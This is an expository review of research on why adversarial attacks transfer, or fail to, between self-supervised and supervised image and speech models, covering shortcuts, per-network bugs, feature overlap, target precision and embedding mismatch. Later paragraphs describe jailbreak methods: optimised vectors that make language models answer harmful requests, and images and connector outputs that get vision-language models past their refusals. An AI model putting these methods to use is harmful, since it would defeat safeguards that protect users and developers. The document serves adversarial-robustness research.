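An attack made on a self-supervised model sometimes fools supervised models and sometimes hardly affects them. Researchers have offered four explanations for the failures. The attack may exploit patterns that matter only to models trained in one way. The two models may have learned different patterns from similar data. The attacker's target may be too specific, or the models may arrange their embeddings differently. No single explanation fits all the results, and the one about embeddings does not apply to attacks that change pixels or sound.

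### Fragile patterns that help a model predict

Most of this debate starts from a theory that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed for supervised classifiers. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has perturbed the image:

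$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network can come to rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears and tails if the texture predicts "cat" equally well. An attacker can reverse the texture without visibly changing the ears. If two networks have learned the same texture, the attack works on both.

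To show that attacks really do use predictive patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat".
3. They stored the perturbed image with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs.

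With randomly chosen classes, the new network labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what was visible in the images would answer wrongly. The network still labelled 43.7% correctly, which it could only have learned to do from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the harder set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set. This result links transfer to shared features, but it covers only five architectures, all trained with labels.

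In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by training a network on images altered to match the embeddings of other images, as in a targeted attack on an encoder. Each altered image was given the label of the image it imitated. The network scored 81.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 94.1% for normal training. A perturbation that imitates an embedding can therefore contain enough information about the target's class for a separate network to learn the class from it.

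### Are these patterns shortcuts?

Li and colleagues, whose grid of CIFAR-10 results showed poor transfer between training methods, think the theory overrates non-robust features. A pattern can help a supervised classifier without being informative more generally. For example, if someone stamps a small mark on every training photograph of a cat, the mark predicts the label "cat" perfectly but contains no information about cats themselves. They argue that a real feature should be useful however a network is trained.

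They built two versions of each dataset by matching embeddings on a supervised network. An ordinary network produced the non-robust version and an adversarially trained network produced the robust one. They then trained new networks on each version in four ways: with labels, with SimCLR, as a masked autoencoder and as a diffusion model. Finally, they fitted linear probes and tested them on ordinary photographs. Their measure is

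$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the altered images}}{\text{accuracy after training on ordinary images}}$$

and they report the worst value across the four training methods.

| Dataset | Non-robust features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The 0.13 should be even lower, because the SimCLR result for that dataset was 0.07. Training with labels on the same non-robust images gave 0.65. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one training method, and that this is why attacks transfer poorly between methods.

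Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.79 may come from the size of the changes rather than the kind of feature. The non-robust changes had a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5, but the robust ones had no limit. A robust image can therefore contain a visible picture of the target class, while a non-robust image contains only a faint trace of it.

The test also requires more than an attack does. If SimCLR trains on a picture of a truck with a faint cat pattern, nothing in its loss indicates that the pattern matters, and the random crops and colour changes may erase it. An attack only requires a network already trained on ordinary photographs to react to the pattern, which could happen even if its training method would never have learned the pattern from the doctored images.

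An experiment in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper avoids much of this difficulty by starting from random noise instead of photographs, so no visible object competed with the patterns taken from self-supervised models. The figures are accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

| Patterns taken from | Trained with labels | Trained with SimCLR | Trained as masked autoencoder | Trained as diffusion model |
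|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The SimCLR row is the best evidence for the shortcut explanation. Even with the correct labels, a supervised network learned little from patterns that another SimCLR network learned a great deal from. The masked autoencoder row is much weaker evidence, because SimCLR learned about as much from the patterns in that row as a masked autoencoder did.

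But not all fragile patterns can be specific to one training method, because attacks on DINO and MAE fooled supervised ImageNet classifiers on a large scale. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, offer a way to reconcile the findings by dividing non-robust features into small patterns bound up with meaningful ones, such as part of the texture of fur, and dataset artefacts unrelated to anything meaningful. Any network that recognises fur may react to the fur texture, however it was trained, so attacks on that texture should transfer widely, while attacks on artefacts may not.

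Results with adversarially trained surrogates are consistent with this explanation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that these surrogates rely on more general features than ordinary ones, and that attacks made with them tend to work on a wider range of models. Yang and Zhou's results with adversarially trained versions of CLIP suggest the same.

### Weaknesses that belong to one network

An attack can also fail to transfer between two networks with the same architecture, training data and training method. Crawford and colleagues trained five copies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. They ran targeted PGD on one copy and measured how much the successful attacks changed the average output of the other four. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between ordinary images of the two classes. They call an attack that barely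 affects the other copies a "bug".

| Budget | Accuracy left on the attacked copy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 on the other copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At small budgets, many successful attacks exploited a weakness of one particular network. At 8/255, almost none did, apparently because the larger budget let the attacker change the features that all the copies shared.

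Explaining failed transfer by bugs would be circular if bugs were identified only by their failure to transfer, so Crawford and colleagues looked for other differences. They made attacks designed not to transfer and trained new networks on the attacked images, labelled with the attacker's target class. The networks learned essentially nothing from these images, with accuracy on ordinary photographs of 11.3% for random target classes and 7.8% for fixed ones. Networks trained on ordinary attacks reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

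Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of the non-transferring images went back to their original label, while ordinary attacks kept the target label 95% of the time. This may explain why UnivIntruder, the attack made on CLIP, depended so heavily on random changes to the image, since an attack that has to survive such changes can't rely on bugs.

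Bugs probably account for some of the failures at small budgets, but they can't explain why attacks in Li and colleagues' grid failed mainly between training methods. Bugs should have hindered transfer among the supervised networks too.

Crawford and colleagues also trained a network on Ilyas and colleagues' robust images, from which an adversarially trained model had supposedly removed the fragile features. The network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks also affected other networks trained on the same images, so they were not bugs. The new networks had evidently built new fragile features out of robust ones. This supports one of Li and colleagues' claims, that the features a network uses depend on how it is trained as well as on the data.

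### Learning enough, or learning nearly everything

Olivier and colleagues started from speech, where attacks did not transfer between copies of one supervised recogniser but did transfer between separately pretrained recognisers. A difference in training method can't explain the failure between copies, so they propose feature overlap as the explanation.

Speech is highly redundant. People can transcribe a recording with most of its frequencies filtered out, so a recogniser needs only some of the available cues. One supervised recogniser may rely on low-frequency cues and another on high-frequency ones, and both can be accurate. In self-supervised pretraining, by contrast, the network has to predict hidden parts of the input itself, and to do this well it should have to learn as many features as it can. Two networks that have both learned nearly all the features will share many of them.

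A toy example shows how this would affect transfer. Suppose the input has three coordinates, where x₁ is an obvious feature and x₂ and x₃ are faint ones that predict the label equally well. Each model adds up its evidence and predicts the first class if the total is positive. The input is (0.5, 0, 0), and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.05.

An attack on the first model in the table lowers x₁ and x₂ by 0.05 each. It leaves x₃ unchanged because that model does not use x₃, so the attacked input is (0.45, −0.05, 0). The attack on the third model, shown in the last column, lowers all three coordinates.

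| Model | Clean score | After an attack on the first model | After an attack on the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 20x₂ | 0.5 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| x₁ + 20x₃ | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₃ | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

The first two models behave like supervised recognisers that have learned different cues. The attack on one barely changes the other's score, although both have the same kind of weakness. The third model has learned both cues, and the attack on the first model narrowly fools it.

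The last column shows that in speech, targeted attacks made on pretrained recognisers failed on those trained from scratch. This is hard for the theory to explain. If a self-supervised model learns nearly every feature, an attack on it should disturb nearly every feature and fool supervised models that use only some of them.

But a real attack may not disturb every feature. In the toy example, an attacker who stopped as soon as the third model's score went below zero could leave x₃ unchanged, and the second model would be safe. The speech attack penalised noise, which similarly favoured stopping once the surrogates produced the target. Real features also share the same audio samples, and noise that pushes one feature towards the target may push another away. This would explain the result, but Olivier and colleagues never tested it. They write that measuring overlap directly would be difficult,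 and offer only a high-level argument that pretraining increases it.

Other researchers have at least shown that overlap can cause transfer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then can't all point in independent directions, so changing one also changes others. In a linear network with encoder matrix W_e, the best way to move an input from class j to class k is

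$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where w_j and w_k are the head's weights for the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Two networks should therefore share an attack when this product points in a similar direction in both. As the arrangement of features became more alike across networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. The data in this experiment were synthetic, and it didn't compare training with and without labels, so it supports the link between overlap and transfer but not the link between self-supervision and overlap.

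For images, that second link looks doubtful. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets using CKA, a score for how similarly two models arrange the same images. The models most like one another were those trained on images with text. Similarities between self-supervised models were more consistent, meaning that if one pair was more alike than another on one dataset, the same tended to be true on other datasets, but this doesn't imply that the models were highly similar. CKA also compares embeddings of unaltered images, so two encoders could score as similar but react differently to small perturbations.

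Self-supervised and supervised image models may learn many of the same features. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, 2020) tested convolutional networks of both kinds on 15 datasets and compared their mistakes with those of people. Both kinds relied heavily on texture and made similar mistakes on individual images. If they also rely on the same fragile textures, that would help explain why attacks on DINO and MAE fool supervised classifiers. It would not explain why attacks transfer poorly between many self-supervised image encoders.

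### The more exact the target, the harder the transfer

Feature overlap may matter more when the attacker wants a precise output. Olivier and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to target, while there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. A more precise target should require the attacker to control more features, and the two models could differ on any of them. In the toy example, a precise target might require a score below −0.3. The attack on the first model reaches −0.55 on that model but only −0.05 on the third, so it fails to transfer.

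They tested the idea with a more exact image attack, in which the attacker chose the top k classes in order instead of only the top one. With k = 3, for instance, the attack might have to make the model rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an aeroplane. They ran PGD on a ResNet-18, tested the images on a ResNet-50, and measured the share of the k positions that held the class the attacker had chosen. Random orderings would score 10%.

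Transfer was above 30% at k = 1 but fell to about 10% as k grew, which means the attacker had no useful control. Success on the attacked network stayed above 95% throughout, so the attack could still reach the harder targets there. The paper gives the budget as 0.03 per pixel in one place and as a Euclidean length of 0.5 in another, which makes the 30% hard to compare with other studies.

Small gaps between class probabilities could also explain part of the fall. The attack assigned the k classes random probabilities that summed to 1. When k is large, classes with adjacent ranks may differ by only a few hundredths, and a tiny difference between the networks can swap their order. Transfer could then fall even if the attack didn't depend on any additional features.

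The speech version had an easier target, since the attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers on the same 100 hours of transcribed speech, with different random seeds and no self-supervised pretraining. At 30 dB, the attack worked on at least 96% of recordings on the attacked recogniser and on an average of 18% on the others, with a range of 11% to 28% across the 20 pairs of recognisers.

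This is a low success rate, but earlier attempts to make copies of DeepSpeech output a complete phrase never succeeded. The two experiments used different recognisers, and Olivier and colleagues don't report how often random noise produces an extra "But". Still, the result suggests that supervised recognisers share some weaknesses, though not enough to let an attacker choose a whole sentence of the transcript. It also agrees with the finding that noise made using pretrained recognisers ruined supervised transcripts without producing the chosen words.

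The precision that targeted attacks require can't fully explain these failures. The same recordings with the same target sentences succeeded on many pretrained recognisers and failed on those trained from scratch, so some difference between the recognisers must matter too. Untargeted attacks also mostly failed to transfer between self-supervised image encoders.

### Do the embedding spaces need to match?

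Two encoders can represent the same information in different coordinates. This might prevent a targeted attack from transferring, since the attack aims at a particular point in one encoder's embedding space. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question most clearly. This is a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who compared SimCLR with supervised training.

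They distinguish between attacks that change a model's input and attacks that add something directly to its internal vectors. They call the first data-space attacks and the second representation-space attacks. Take a model with encoder φ and linear head w, and a second model that computes exactly the same function in different coordinates:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

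Here Q is an invertible matrix. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the second model's output is

$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)=f(x+\delta)$$

so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector v to the embedding, the first model's output changes by w·v and the second's by w·Qv. These are usually different.

For example, suppose the first toy model has embedding (x₁, x₂) and head weights (1, 20). A second model with embedding (x₂, x₁) and head weights (20, 1) gives every input the same score as the first. Changing the input to (0.45, −0.05, 0) gives a score of −0.55 in both models. Adding (0, −0.05) to the clean input's embedding instead lowers the first model's score to −0.5. The second model's score falls only to 0.45, because the addition changes x₁ instead of x₂.

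Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens when Q is a random rotation in H dimensions. The harm to the second model, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero, and its typical size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For a 384-dimensional embedding, like that of the smallest DINOv2, this is about 4%, and the attack is as likely to help the second model as to hurt it.

Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed, and optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images of one class be classified as another. When they added it to the pixels, it worked about as well on unseen networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. When they added it after one of the hidden layers, it worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on unseen ones. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because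 the networks still differed little there. The perturbation budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0, were very large if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the pixel results don't show that subtle attacks would transfer equally well.

They found the same pattern in language models. They optimised 80 vectors that go into a model ahead of the user's text and make it answer harmful requests. These vectors rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose internal vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. The attack often transferred between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

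The attacks on image encoders described so far use embeddings to guide the search but change the image itself, so they are data-space attacks by Gupta and colleagues' definition. As explained earlier, such an attack would also work on a copy of the encoder with rotated embeddings. For other matrices Q, the remaining distance to the target can grow, but at most by the largest factor by which Q⁻¹ stretches any vector. A mismatch in coordinates therefore can't explain why an attack on DINOv2 fails on DeiT III. The two networks must react differently to the same change in pixels, so the question is again which features they use.

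Gupta and colleagues make one exception for vision-language models, where a small connecting network translates the image encoder's output for the language model. They argue that giving the language model an image is therefore almost like adding vectors inside it. The connecting network differs from model to model, which would explain why two earlier studies couldn't transfer image "jailbreaks" (images that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). The attack did transfer when Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors the connecting network outputs instead of the image.

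This can't be a general rule for images, since attacks made on public encoders now often control how closed commercial models describe a picture. Gupta and colleagues note that the successful attacks had easier goals, which is another hint that the target matters. A universal jailbreak has to override the model's refusals on any request, while the successful attacks fit the noise to one image and only need the model to describe something else.

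### Which results does each explanation predict?

The table compares the three explanations that can apply to changes in pixels or sound. A "no" means the explanation predicts something different or gives no reason for the result.

| Result | Shortcuts | Feature overlap | Target precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks passed among supervised CIFAR-10 classifiers but poorly between training methods | Yes | Only if supervised classifiers share more features with each other | No |
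| Copies of DeepSpeech didn't pass on whole phrases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained speech recognisers passed on sentences, while those trained from scratch didn't | Only the failure between the two groups | Yes | No |
| Noise ruined supervised transcripts but didn't produce the chosen sentence | No | Partly | Yes |
| Attacks on DINO and MAE fooled supervised ImageNet classifiers | No | Yes | Partly, because any error counted |
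| Untargeted attacks mostly failed between 18 self-supervised image encoders | Only if each method has its own shortcuts | No | No |

Overlap and precision together explain the speech results well. The image results are harder to explain this way, partly because the experiments used different attacks, budgets and encoders.

A better experiment would train several supervised and several self-supervised encoders on the same images, with the same architecture and similar accuracy. It would then run the same strong attack from each encoder to every other, at several budgets, and measure how often the attack causes any error, produces a chosen class, and produces an ordered list of classes. If shortcuts are responsible, attacks should transfer between encoders trained by the same method but not between those trained by different methods, even when any error counts as success. If self-supervision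 increases overlap, attacks should transfer more easily among the self-supervised encoders than among the supervised ones. If the main obstacle is the precision that targeted attacks require, most of the failures should disappear when any error counts.

Researchers could use the same encoders to measure overlap more directly. They could repeat Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment for every pair, training one kind of network on attacks made against another, and check whether the resulting accuracy predicts transfer. To test for a mismatch in coordinates, they could fit a linear map from one encoder's embeddings to another's using clean images, then apply it to attacked ones. If the map still predicts the second encoder's embeddings, the two differ mainly in their coordinates and the attack should transfer. If it works only on clean images, the encoders represent those images similarly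 but are sensitive to different perturbations.
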